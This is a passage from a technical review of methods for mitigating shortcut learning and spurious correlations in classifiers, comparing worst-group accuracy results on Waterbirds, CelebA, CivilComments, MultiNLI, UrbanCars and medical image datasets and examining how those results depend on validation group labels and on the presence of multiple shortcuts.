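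AFR does not need to stop the first model early because it uses held-out examples. On Waterbirds, $\gamma = 4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight. On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the group of blond men, so it receives most of the added weight.

Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to compute balanced weights for CelebA from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed too, so a better formula would not solve this problem. Retraining the last layer with weights based on the true groups reached about 86% worst-group accuracy, compared with 82.0% for AFR. The features therefore supported a better classifier than the one learned with inferred weights.

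RAD-UW, a method by Stromberg and colleagues, uses the last layer for both steps. It first fits a linear classifier with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights strong enough to limit it to the most predictive features, usually the shortcut. It then upweights the examples this classifier gets wrong when fitting a second linear classifier. On CelebA, replacing the first classifier's penalty with one on the squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing features, lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4%. The same change in the second classifier lowered it by only 0.9 points.

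### Correct-N-Contrast: changing the features

Correct-N-Contrast trains a new network whose features should depend less on the shortcut. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, compare each example, called the anchor, with two kinds of partner:

- **Positives** have the same class as the anchor but a different prediction from the first model. Training pulls their features towards the anchor's.
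- **Negatives** have a different class but the same prediction. Training pushes their features away.

If the anchor is a waterbird on water that the first model classifies correctly, its positives are waterbirds that the model misclassified as landbirds, probably because they were on land. Its negatives are landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, probably because they were on water. The anchor then shares its background with the negatives but not the positives, so the network has to use the bird itself to represent the anchor as more similar to the positives.

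Let $z$ be the anchor's feature vector, $z_m^+$ those of its positives and $z_n^-$ those of its negatives, all scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss for positive $m$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z_m^+/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{z \cdot z_k^+/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{z \cdot z_n^-/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With one positive, one negative and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 6.0 if the similarities are 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.002 if they are the other way round. Training minimises a weighted average of this loss and the usual cross-entropy.

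Zhang and colleagues also prove why bringing a class's groups together should help. Let $A_y$ be the largest average distance between the features of two groups in class $y$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the class's worst-group loss and its average loss is at most

$$B\,C_1 A_y + C_2 \max_g \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups in the class, $B$ limits the size of the last layer's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. If two groups have nearly the same features, a last layer of limited size cannot treat them very differently. For the 56 waterbirds on land, though, the second term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss at $\delta = 0.05$, so the bound guarantees little on Waterbirds. Small distances are also not enough by themselves, since a network that gave every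 image the same features would have none. The negatives and the cross-entropy loss prevent this.

The choice of positives and negatives matters more than the contrastive loss itself. When Zhang and colleagues chose them by class alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as for ERM, compared with 88.5% for the full method. They also tested noisy labels on a coloured MNIST by randomly replacing a quarter of the true colour labels. The noise hurt Correct-N-Contrast less than upweighting with the same labels as in Just Train Twice, but worst-group accuracy still fell from 80.6% to 53.2%, compared with a fall from 78.4% to 43.6% for upweighting. Correct-N-Contrast is also slow. Qiu and colleagues found that it took on average 6.5 times as long as ERM, whereas AFR took only 6% longer than ERM.

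Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, adapt the contrastive approach to fully trained networks, which may make too few training errors to supply partners. They cluster the network's features and use the clusters in place of predictions. They then keep the weights fixed and learn which to remove, so that examples no longer group by shortcut.

### Which labelling errors matter

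Missing some bias-conflicting examples at random does little harm to the balance. If the first model in the bird example flagged only half of the 25 bias-conflicting images and no others, resampling would still give bias-conflicting images 51% of the weight, though the second model would see less variety among them. If the first model flagged all 25 but also wrongly flagged 50 ordinary images, the share would fall to 17%. Precision therefore matters more for resampling than Kumar suggests, unless the second model already fits those ordinary images well.

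Random errors in the shortcut labels are harmless if the groups are already balanced. Setting $c = 0.5$ in the formula by Stromberg and colleagues gives 50% at every error rate. They saw almost no effect of such errors on Waterbirds, where they retrained the last layer on the balanced validation images. On CelebA, however, RAD-UW, which does not use shortcut labels, outperformed both upweighting and discarding by group once 10% of those labels were wrong.

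Errors that depend on the class are more serious because reweighting then mainly changes the balance between classes, as it did for Just Train Twice on CelebA.

Wrong class labels do the most damage, because upweighting them trains the second model to give the wrong answer. If 10 of the 50 wrongly flagged images have the wrong class label, they make up 2% of their class but receive 12% of its weight with $\lambda = 50$ and up to 13% with group DRO. In experiments with mislabelled data, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that Just Train Twice mainly upweighted the mislabelled examples and then memorised them. Its own method upweights only sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out, which excludes random labelling mistakes. This method gave better worst-group accuracy on noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

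Group DRO can put too much weight on a group with wrong labels, since the loss on mislabelled examples stays high unless the network memorises them. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) trained a small model on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO put all its weight on the group with the flipped labels instead of the small group it should have helped.

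## Results when one shortcut dominates, and how far they depend on validation labels

On the four standard benchmarks, Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training (ERM) by an average of 16.2 points, and Learning from Failure by 9.8. But they chose the settings of every method with a group-labelled validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, both methods scored below ERM.

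### Scores on the four benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The figures for ERM, Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and group DRO come from Liu and colleagues. Those for EIIL, ExMap and neural classification trees come from Garg and colleagues, and the rest come from the CHORD paper by Li and colleagues. Three of the methods appear here for the first time in this report. Evidential Alignment uses a model's uncertainty to find and reduce its bias, ShortcutProbe looks for shortcuts in a model's features, and uLA infers groups using a self-supervised network.

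| Method | Use of group labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Choosing settings | 47.2 / 95.6 | 72.6 / 97.3 | 57.4 / 92.6 | 67.9 / 82.4 |
| Learning from Failure | Choosing settings | 77.2 / 85.1 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 58.8 / 92.5 | 70.2 / 80.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 81.1 / 88.0 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 72.6 / 78.6 |
| EIIL | Choosing settings | 81.3 / 89.5 | 87.3 / 93.1 | – | – |
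| Correct-N-Contrast | Choosing settings | 88.8 / 89.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 | – |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 82.0 / 91.3 | 90.4 / 94.2 | 68.7 / 89.8 | 73.4 / 81.4 |
| uLA | None by design (disputed) | 86.5 / 93.9 | 86.1 / 91.5 | – | – |
| ExMap | None | 84.4 / 91.8 | 92.5 / 96.0 | – | – |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 83.4 / 91.4 | 90.8 / 95.0 | 79.9 / 88.5 | 74.3 / 82.6 |
| Evidential Alignment | None | 84.4 / 92.3 | 92.2 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 87.1 | 74.5 / 80.6 |
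| NSF (2025) | None | 84.3 / 88.7 | 91.1 / 95.7 | 79.5 / 87.2 | 73.1 / 80.4 |
| Neural classification trees (2026) | None | 86.1 / 88.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 | – | – |
| CHORD (2026) | None | 89.1 / 90.8 | 93.1 / 95.5 | 80.5 / 88.2 | 75.3 / 81.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Last layer and settings | 88.3 / 91.3 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and settings | 88.9 / 92.9 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

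CHORD has the highest worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets, and its mean of 84.5% exceeds group DRO's 82.0%. That lead comes entirely from CivilComments, since on the other three datasets CHORD averages 85.8% and group DRO 86.0%. In the text, Li and colleagues compare CHORD's mean with that of NSF, their earlier method (82.0%), but Evidential Alignment has a higher mean than NSF in the same table (82.8%).

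The CivilComments column needs particular caution, because its scores may be weak evidence of how well the newer methods find shortcuts. The older methods all score about 70% or less, including those that use group labels, while the four most recent ones score about 80%. MultiNLI, the other text dataset, shows no such jump. Li and colleagues write that all the methods share the same group definitions, but a jump this uniform suggests something other than the methods may have changed. LaBonte and colleagues had also reached 80.5% by adjusting the last layer on randomly chosen held-out comments.

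Methods that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy. Just Train Twice loses 4.2 points of average accuracy relative to ERM overall, and 7.6 on CelebA. CHORD loses about 3. CHORD also works with a vision transformer in place of the usual ResNet-50, raising worst-group accuracy from 79.0% to 89.4% on Waterbirds and from 39.7% to 87.4% on CelebA.

### What "75% of the gap" averages over

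Liu and colleagues summarise their results by saying that Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The figure is the mean of four very different shares:

| Dataset | Gap between ERM and group DRO | Closed by Just Train Twice | Closed by Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 18.8 points | 75% | 29% |
| CelebA | 41.7 points | 81% | 72% |
| MultiNLI | 9.8 points | 48% | 23% |
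| CivilComments | 12.5 points | 95% | 11% |

The low share on MultiNLI is consistent with the error set there, which has little to do with negation. The share is highest on CivilComments, at 95%, but Liu and colleagues note that just balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. Their group DRO model was also trained on coarser groups than those used for scoring. Without CivilComments, the mean share is 68%.

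### Which methods use validation labels

Published tables differ on which methods use group labels for validation. Li and colleagues mark Just Train Twice and AFR as using none in the NSF paper from December 2025, but as using them in the CHORD paper from November 2026. The CHORD paper is correct about Just Train Twice, since Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy. Garg and colleagues also list Correct-N-Contrast as using group labels for validation, but Li and colleagues mark it as using no group labels in both papers.

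Even the ERM figures depend on these labels. Liu and colleagues tuned all their methods, including ERM, for worst-group accuracy, but both papers by Li and colleagues reuse the resulting 72.6% and 47.2% and mark ERM as label-free.

A method can also get group information without using group labels. For example, NSF and CHORD learn from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, and building that set required knowing the images' backgrounds. Liu and colleagues had already described using a balanced validation set as a second way of relying on group information, alongside tuning for worst-group accuracy.

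### Tuning for average accuracy

To measure how much the validation labels contribute, Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings again, this time by average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy under both criteria.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
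| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All six figures in the columns tuned for average accuracy are below ERM's 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison is unfair to the three methods, because ERM still benefited from the group labels. Sagawa and colleagues had measured 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA for ERM with default settings. Compared with these figures, Just Train Twice without group labels performs about the same as ERM, and Learning from Failure does much worse.

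This happens because models that use the shortcut tend to have higher average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the Just Train Twice model with the best worst-group accuracy averages 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ERM, so tuning for average accuracy favours models closer to ERM. Just Train Twice is identical to ERM when the error set has a weight of 1. Learning from Failure has no such setting, which may be why its worst-group accuracy falls further. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker penalties on large network weights and longer training, both of which make it easier for a network to memorise the bias-conflicting examples.

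Even with true group labels for the training set, group DRO still needs tuning. In the CHORD paper, Li and colleagues trained it with the correct labels but without tuning on two collections of emotional speech, CREMA-D and MEAD. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over several definitions of the groups, was 59.2% on CREMA-D and 47.3% on MEAD, slightly below ERM's 59.6% and 48.4%.

### How small the validation set can be

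A validation set needs far fewer labels than a training set, and Liu and colleagues tested how far they could shrink it. They chose the settings of Just Train Twice with smaller and smaller parts of each validation set:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

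The paper's caption places the drop at one twentieth on CelebA, but in the reported figures it occurs on Waterbirds. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and a twentieth is about 60, of which only about 7 would be waterbirds on land. A single image changes that group's accuracy by 14 points, so the choice of settings depends heavily on chance. A twentieth of the CelebA validation set is still 993 photographs, but only 8 or 9 of them would show blond men. The stable result on CelebA may therefore be partly due to luck, or to several settings working about equally well.

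Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested an even smaller set. They evaluated group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which are often compared with Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, but did not test those two methods. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

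On a version of CelebA hair colour where 98% of each class had the usual gender, ordinary training reached 38.2% worst-group accuracy. Even with the true group labels, deep feature reweighting reached only 35.8% and group DRO 39.4%. These figures somewhat understate both methods, because deep feature reweighting had to reuse images the network had already fitted and group DRO started from a trained, biased network. Delzer and Bender conclude that choosing models using only two images per rare group is "inherently unreliable". In some of their tests, replacing the true group labels with less accurate ones improved the result.

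### Choosing settings without group labels

One alternative is to infer groups on the validation set too, as in uLA, which Tsirigotis and colleagues proposed in 2023. uLA fits a simple classifier to the features of a network pretrained without class labels, and treats the predicted class as a stand-in for the shortcut value. Each combination of true and predicted class defines a pseudo-group in both the training and validation sets. uLA uses the training pseudo-groups to adjust the main model's scores during training, and selects settings by accuracy balanced across the validation pseudo-groups.

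uLA's 86.5% on CelebA is 5.4 points above Just Train Twice, and on Waterbirds the two are about level. Both papers by Li and colleagues nevertheless list uLA among the methods that use group labels for validation, although Tsirigotis and colleagues designed it to avoid them.

The neural classification trees and XRM also choose their settings without group labels, and both criteria closely tracked true worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The trees' criterion is the lowest accuracy on any validation pseudo-group. It also tracked worst-group accuracy closely on CelebA, where the validation set is not balanced, but only weakly on the MNIST version with few eights.

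Accuracy on an impure pseudo-group can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a validation pseudo-group contains 25 bias-conflicting images and 50 others. Model A classifies 60% of the bias-conflicting images and 95% of the others correctly, and model B classifies 80% of both correctly. Accuracy on the whole pseudo-group is 83% for A and 80% for B, so the criterion selects A, although B is 20 percentage points more accurate on the bias-conflicting images.

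Inferred validation groups rely on the same assumption as inferred training groups, that the easier feature is the shortcut. If the easier feature is the intended one, training suppresses it and validation on the inferred groups favors the resulting model. True group labels can reveal this mistake because they contain outside information about which feature is the shortcut.

Worst-class accuracy is a simpler criterion that needs only the class labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang et al.) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found it surprisingly effective for choosing models. It is less informative when few validation examples go against the shortcut. On Waterbirds, ERM correctly classifies 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on the whole waterbird class is 84.5% if half the waterbirds are on land, as in the actual validation set. If only 5% were on land, as in the training set, it would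 be 95.1%, which almost completely hides the low accuracy on that group.

### Class balancing and stronger baselines

Some of the improvement attributed to finding shortcuts may come from correcting class imbalance. Idrissi and colleagues found that simple baselines, which balance classes or groups by discarding or reweighting examples, were competitive with specialised methods. Balancing the classes matches Just Train Twice on CelebA and group DRO on CivilComments, even though it needs no first model and no group labels for training.

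On Waterbirds, class balancing helps little, but the 14-point advantage over ERM that Liu and colleagues measured for Just Train Twice almost disappears against a stronger ERM baseline. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ordinary training, and LaBonte and colleagues list 85.6% for Just Train Twice. Idrissi and colleagues also used validation group labels to select their ERM model, so their result shows how well ordinary training can do with those labels and no second stage.

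In a broader comparison, Yang and colleagues found that existing algorithms help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but do little when some attribute values are merely rare. This fits the small gains on MultiNLI, which they class under attribute imbalance. Delzer and Bender note that ordinary training matched or exceeded specialised methods in several independent benchmarks.

In Garg and colleagues' results, the benefit of Just Train Twice depends on how poorly ERM does on the worst group. On their five-class Colored MNIST, where colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images, worst-group accuracy is 0.0% for ERM, 74.5% for Just Train Twice and 78.5% for group DRO. On the MNIST version with few eights, ERM reaches 93.9%, and Just Train Twice lowers this to 92.2%. The method is thus most useful when a shortcut dominates, but it is hard to know in advance whether one does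 without group labels.

### Choosing the checkpoint by bias-conflicting accuracy

Papers that build on Learning from Failure often report accuracy only on bias-conflicting test images, which can hide large drops in accuracy on bias-aligned ones. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) object that several of these papers, naming those on feature swapping, BiasEnsemble and SelecMix, also use that test accuracy to choose which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, to report. Choosing this way makes the scores too optimistic.

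Seo and colleagues reran the methods and reported each at two checkpoints. They chose one by accuracy on a validation set with the same bias as the training data, and the other by accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting images first, then on bias-aligned images. The Waterbirds training set had no bias-conflicting images, and the BFFHQ training set had 5%.

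| Dataset and method | Checkpoint chosen on validation data | Checkpoint with best bias-conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 21.7% / 95.1% | 34.2% / 93.7% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 39.9% / 83.5% | 71.6% / 63.6% |
| Waterbirds, SelecMix | 54.7% / 84.2% | 83.7% / 27.9% |
| BFFHQ, ERM | 76.9% / 99.2% | 80.8% / 98.7% |
| BFFHQ, Learning from Failure | 72.6% / 89.8% | 79.0% / 82.7% |
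| BFFHQ, SelecMix | 76.3% / 72.8% | 82.9% / 61.3% |

On Waterbirds, Learning from Failure scores almost 32 points higher on bias-conflicting images at the second checkpoint than at the first, but 20 points lower on bias-aligned ones. SelecMix classifies 83.7% of the bias-conflicting images correctly but only 27.9% of the bias-aligned ones. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the model has apparently learned to predict against the background. On BFFHQ, SelecMix is 2 points better than ERM on bias-conflicting images at its best checkpoint, but 37 points worse on bias-aligned ones. Learning from Failure is worse than ERM on both kinds of image at either checkpoint.

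If every validation image is bias-aligned, choosing a checkpoint on that data favours the one that relies most on the shortcut. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a less biased validation set. Their method can produce one by using a vision-language model to find attributes associated with a class and an image editor to change them. At the checkpoint chosen on biased validation data, the method reached 58.3% on the bias-conflicting Waterbirds images and 91.5% on the bias-aligned ones.

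Worst-group accuracy largely avoids the problem because it is the lowest accuracy across all groups, so a model with 27.9% accuracy on bias-aligned images cannot score above 27.9%. The objection therefore applies mainly to results on BFFHQ, Colored MNIST and similar datasets, and much less to the four benchmarks in the first table.

### Medical images

The most favourable medical results come from CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays labelled ill or not ill. Li and colleagues used the groups defined in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The Just Train Twice figures appear only in the NSF paper.

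| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.2% | 89.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| NSF | 70.2% | 81.9% |
| CHORD | 71.4% | 81.6% |
| Group DRO | 74.5% | 78.9% |

Just Train Twice closes 67% of the gap to group DRO and CHORD closes 93%, but both lower average accuracy substantially. In the NSF paper, Li and colleagues' heatmaps highlight medical devices for the original network and clinically relevant areas for the corrected one. However, they state that CheXpert has no specified spurious attribute. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between groups comes from a shortcut and how much from other causes, such as harder cases in some groups.

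Just Train Twice did worse than ERM on the skin-lesion photographs. Garg and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It fell from 0.957 with ERM to 0.892 with Just Train Twice on all lesions, and from 0.922 to 0.862 on lesions without a coloured patch. Group DRO with the true labels reached only 0.923 on the lesions without a patch, and the neural classification trees 0.924, so there was almost nothing to gain on this measure, even though the coloured patches are an obvious shortcut.

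Delzer and Bender inferred the groups from a few hundred medical images using SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of a network's decisions, much as ExMap does. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they marked the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional plot.

The table gives worst-group accuracies on two datasets. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and the shortcut is the colour cast that distinguishes two hospitals. In the version shown here, 98% of the cancer images come from one hospital, while the healthy images are split evenly between the two. The other dataset contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. The task is to identify the follicle's growth stage, and the shortcut is its size.

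| Method | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.1% | 48.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting, true groups | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting, inferred groups | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| Group DRO, inferred groups | 38.6% | 59.3% |

Group DRO gained more than 33 points on Camelyon17 with the true groups but did worse than ERM with the inferred ones. SpRAy assigned the correct hospital to only 64.5% and 71.3% of the images in its two groups of healthy tissue. In a second version of Camelyon17, where each class came almost entirely from a different hospital, the clusters instead reflected a black bar that covered part of some images. On CelebA, they reflected background colour rather than gender. Delzer and Bender obtained consistently accurate groups only for a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, where the shortcut was background brightness.

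### Language models

Recent language tests still use relatively small classifiers. CHORD's results on MultiNLI and CivilComments, for example, are for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use large language models to find the shortcuts of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar network. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A large language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a rule that a computer can check, such as whether a sentence contains a certain word.
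2. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data keep only the rules that predict a label in both.
3. Another step edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.
4. The rules that pass define groups for deep feature reweighting.

The third step tests whether the classifier uses the pattern, which an error set does not show. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but this alone does not show that BERT relies on the word. Of ten patterns tested, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The method rediscovered the known negation and word-overlap shortcuts and improved accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. For sentiment classification, it found no patterns that the classifiers relied on, and using the remaining patterns for debiasing did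 not help.

On CivilComments, the automatically defined groups gave 70.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as deep feature reweighting with hand-labelled identities. Ravuru and Srivastava scored all 16 combinations of toxicity and identity, and their result is closer to the older figures in the first table than to the 80% of the recent methods. They also applied the first two steps to RewardBench2, a set of preference data for testing reward models, and found interpretable correlations, but they did not test whether any reward model relied on them.

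## What happens when several shortcuts coexist

The benchmarks in the previous section each test a single shortcut, so they cannot show whether a method that reduces the harm from one shortcut increases the harm from another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues built a dataset with two known shortcuts to test this. Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and EIIL all reduced the harm from one shortcut, but on images where only the other shortcut was misleading, they did worse than ordinary training. For Just Train Twice and EIIL, training the first model for one more epoch reversed which shortcut became less harmful and which became more harmful.

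### UrbanCars

Each image in the dataset, UrbanCars, is a composite of a car in the centre, another object to its right and a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is also either urban (such as an alley) or country (such as a forest road), and the object is either urban (such as a fire hydrant or stop sign) or country (such as a cow or horse).

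The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images. The two are independent within each class, which gives four kinds of image. *GRIT* (2025) lists the exact counts.

| Background | Object | Share of training data | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Misleads | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Misleads | 4.75% | 190 |
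| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 10 |

The two classes are the same size, so upweighting cannot help just by correcting a class imbalance, as it can on Waterbirds and CelebA. The test set has 125 images of each combination of car, background and object.

Worst-group accuracy says little about the separate shortcuts here, because the worst group is usually one where both mislead. Li and colleagues therefore start from in-distribution accuracy, which weights the four kinds of image by their training shares, and measure how far accuracy falls below it in three cases:

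- The **background gap** is the drop on images where only the background misleads.
- The **object gap** is the drop on images where only the object misleads.
- The **combined gap** is the drop on images where both mislead.

A method amplifies a shortcut if that shortcut's gap is larger with the method than with ERM. The table gives the gaps in percentage points and, for Just Train Twice and EIIL, how long the first model trained. The last column is in-distribution accuracy minus the combined gap.

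| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 | 55.8% |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 | 42.5% |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 | 50.6% |
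| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 | 45.9% |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 | 29.0% |

EIIL shows the largest trade-off between the two shortcuts. When the first model is trained for one epoch, EIIL's background gap is about a quarter of ERM's, but its object gap is more than twice ERM's. These trade-offs occur even though Li and colleagues used validation labels for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training the second model.

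DebiAN amplifies neither shortcut, but its results barely differ from ERM's. One reason may be that it never gives an image more than twice the usual weight. Even if it found every image with a misleading background, doubling their weight would only lower the weighted share of images with matching backgrounds from 95% to 90.5%.

### Why one more epoch changes the result

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues measured how often an ordinary network's predictions agreed with each cue early in training. They used the validation set, where car, background and object are unrelated, so a cue that has no influence agrees with the predictions 50% of the time.

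| Training so far | Agreement with background | Agreement with object | Agreement with car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 82.6% | 60.6% | 55.2% |
| 2 epochs | about 71% | 71% to 72% | 63.4% |

For the second epoch, the paper's text gives 71.2% for the background and 71.8% for the object, while its plot shows 71.0% and 71.2%. In both, the object's figure is no longer below the background's.

After one epoch, the network mostly follows the background, so most of its errors are on images where the background suggests the wrong label. A second model trained with extra weight on those errors learns to ignore the background, but nothing discourages it from using the object as a shortcut. Learning from Failure has the same problem, because its first model keeps relying on the shortcut it learned first.

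The explanation fits the second epoch less well. If the first model follows both shortcuts about equally, its errors should include similar numbers of both kinds of conflicting image, and one might expect the second model to improve on both. Instead, Just Train Twice and EIIL narrowed the object gap by 4 to 6 points and widened the background gap by 6 to 8. Counting each kind of image in the second-epoch error set would help explain this.

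Training the first model much longer does not solve the problem. When it was trained for 40, 50 or 60 epochs, the range that works on Waterbirds, all three gaps for Just Train Twice stayed within 1.3 points of ERM's. By then, the first model had probably memorised most of the conflicting images, which left few errors to upweight.

### Balancing one shortcut leaves the other

A perfect error set for one shortcut would not prevent the trade. Suppose the first model misclassifies exactly the images where the background misleads. In each class, these are 200 of the 4,000 images, and the object matches the car in 190 of them, or 95%. Repeating the error set 19 times changes the data as follows:

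| Background | Object | Images before | Images after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 3,610 | 3,610 | 47.5% |
| Misleads | Matches | 190 | 3,610 | 47.5% |
| Matches | Misleads | 190 | 190 | 2.5% |
| Misleads | Misleads | 10 | 190 | 2.5% |

The background now matches the car only half the time, so it no longer helps predict the label. The object still matches the car 95% of the time. Because the two shortcuts are independent within each class, no weighting based on the background alone can change that rate.

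Balancing both shortcuts would require weights of 1, 19, 19 and 361 for the four kinds of image, but Just Train Twice applies only one weight to its whole error set. Even with the right weights, the second model would train on the same 10 images per class 361 times each.

The reweighting also raises the share of images where both shortcuts mislead, from 0.25% to 2.5%. This may help explain why accuracy on those images improves even when one gap widens.

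Adding shortcuts makes images where every shortcut misleads rarer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each predicting the correct label 95% of the time. The expected number of training images where all four mislead is 0.05, so there are usually none. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% for ERM and 0.2% for Just Train Twice. Group DRO reached only 34.4%, although it had the true labels for all four shortcuts.

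### True labels for one shortcut do the same

Li and colleagues also trained group DRO on UrbanCars with true labels for the background, the object or both. They compared it with a simpler method that discards images until all labelled groups are the same size. A negative gap in the table means accuracy was higher than the in-distribution average.

| Method | Labelled shortcuts | Background gap | Object gap | Accuracy when both mislead |
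|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 75.2% |
| Discarding images | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 56.8% |
| Discarding images | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 30.7% |
| Discarding images | Both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 64.8% |

With labels for only one shortcut, both methods amplify the other, so wrong labels cannot be the main cause of the trade-off. EIIL passes its inferred groups to group DRO. With a one-epoch first model, its two gaps (4.2 and 24.7) are almost the same as those of group DRO with true background labels (4.2 and 26.9), so EIIL did very well at inferring the background labels.

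In practice, discarding images by background follows the arithmetic above. It leaves 200 images for each combination of car and background, or 800 in total, and the object still matches the car in about 95% of them. The background gap disappears, but the object gap triples. Some of that increase may come from having only a tenth of the data to learn what the cars look like.

Labels for both shortcuts help much more. With them, Group DRO correctly classifies 75.2% of the images where both shortcuts mislead, compared with 28.4% for ERM. Discarding images until both shortcuts are balanced leaves 10 images per combination, or 80 in total, and in-distribution accuracy falls to 71.1%.

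### What a wider gap measures

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* claims in its title that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others, and the slides by Li and colleagues present this as the result of a benchmark of 26 methods. This summary omits the improvement on images where both shortcuts mislead the model. Just Train Twice, with its first model trained for one epoch, raises accuracy on those images from 28% to 56%, although it amplifies the object shortcut.

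The paper's own results also include exceptions. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs and uses no first model, narrowed all three gaps, though it narrowed the background gap by only 0.3 points. Its accuracy when both shortcuts mislead was 61.2%, higher than that of any method in the first UrbanCars results table.

A wider gap also need not mean that the network relies more on the shortcut. The object gap is measured on images where the background is right, and an ordinary network does well on these partly because the background compensates for the misleading object. Alavi analyses this effect in a linear model, where every cue adds evidence for the class it suggests. A cue that is right with probability $p$ in training contributes

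$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The background and the object each indicate the right class 95% of the time, so each contributes 2.94. Suppose the car's own appearance indicates the right class 90% of the time, which contributes 2.20. The table gives the total evidence for the right class when the car's appearance is not misleading. The model classifies the image correctly if the total is positive.

| Image | Using both shortcuts | Ignoring the background |
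|---|---|---|
| Both match | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Only background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 |
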